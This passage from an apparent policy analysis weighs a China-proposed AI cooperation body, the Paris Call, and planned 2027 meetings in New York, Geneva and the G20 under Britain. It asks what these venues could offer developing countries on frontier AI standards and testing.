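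Chinese officials said in 2025 that its purposes were to cooperate on innovation, help developing countries build capacity, and align rules and technical standards. The first two directly address what Bangladesh or Nigeria asks for. The third could matter more in the long run, because a body that aligns standards among 29 countries may end up writing those standards.

It has so far not publicly set any duty for companies that train frontier models, so Pakistan's joining does not require DeepSeek to test its models differently. On the same day as Li's proposal, China published an action plan for global AI governance that called for systems to test and evaluate risks and for sharing information about threats. Chinese policy therefore already touches on measures close to what Finland and Norway want. But the plan appealed to governments and did not make any company answerable to anyone abroad.

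The organisation also has a problem over who writes its rules. China proposed it, planned to host it in Shanghai and has by far the strongest AI industry among the countries likely to join. The questions African tax officials asked about the OECD apply here too: whether each member has a vote, who funds the budget, and whether later members can reopen what the founders settled. A large African membership does not answer these questions, since they also arose at the OECD, where most members of the Inclusive Framework are not rich countries.

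Still, the Paris Call may appeal less to a finance minister, because it offers safety promises and a future repository while the other text offers training and technology. Neither text prevents a government from joining the other, but a country with a small foreign ministry may well send its one AI specialist to the meeting that offers equipment.

### What the meetings of 2027 could decide

Three meetings next year could take up a minimum standard, and they give developing countries very different positions.

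| Meeting | Date in 2027 | Most it could produce | Who has a seat | How it decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Dialogue, New York | 3–4 May | Common understandings on priorities | Every UN member state | Consultation, with no power to adopt rules |
| AI summit, Geneva | 21–22 June | A declaration and company pledges | Probably whoever Switzerland invites | Each participant signs or declines |
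| G20 under Britain | During the year | Shared principles and standards | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Consensus among members |

The Dialogue is the only one of the three in which Barbados and the United States take part on formally equal terms. Child protection stood out among the recurring themes of the first Dialogue, according to the Center on International Cooperation. It may be the easiest subject for a common understanding, and one would be worthwhile given how many children have already had their pictures turned into sexualised deepfakes. But an understanding on child protection would not settle how developers should test whether a frontier model can help with cyberattacks.

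Governments that want a vote will have to wait until September, when the General Assembly, where each state has one vote, reviews the Global Digital Compact. A majority there could ask for work to begin on the institution that the Call for Control mentions, but could not make the United States join it or pay for it.

The Geneva summit continues the series that began at Bletchley Park, and its theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to Jahangir and Hendrix. Nobody votes at these summits, and their most useful results have been promises by companies, such as the Seoul pledges on safety frameworks and the New Delhi pledges on multilingual benchmarks. Geneva is therefore the most likely place for developers to promise something specific to poorer countries, such as free access for regional testers. The summit starts less than seven weeks after the Dialogue ends, so governments with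 few diplomats would benefit from preparing for both at once.

Britain has the most ambitious plan. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the UN he would seek a single set of global principles and standards through the G20, and Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) reports that Britain still held to this plan after the Paris meeting. The G20's membership suits a frontier standard in one respect, because it includes both the United States and China. India, Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and the African Union are also members, but Pakistan, Bangladesh and Barbados are not.

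The G20 can adopt a declaration without every member's support, as it did at the Johannesburg summit in November 2025, when the United States stayed away and Argentina refused to endorse the text. Britain could try the same with AI principles, but without the United States it would have roughly the coalition that signed in Paris, plus China if Beijing agreed. To meet American objections, Britain would probably have to drop anything that resembles an institution.

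A G20 seat is not entirely secure either. The same month, President Trump announced that South Africa, a full member, would not be invited to the 2026 summit in Miami. Britain can invite South Africa back and, as hosts usually do, add guests, who can speak but cannot block a text. Kenya, which signed the Call for Control at its launch and tests models alongside the British institute, would have to attend as a guest or rely on the African Union to speak for it and more than 50 other states.
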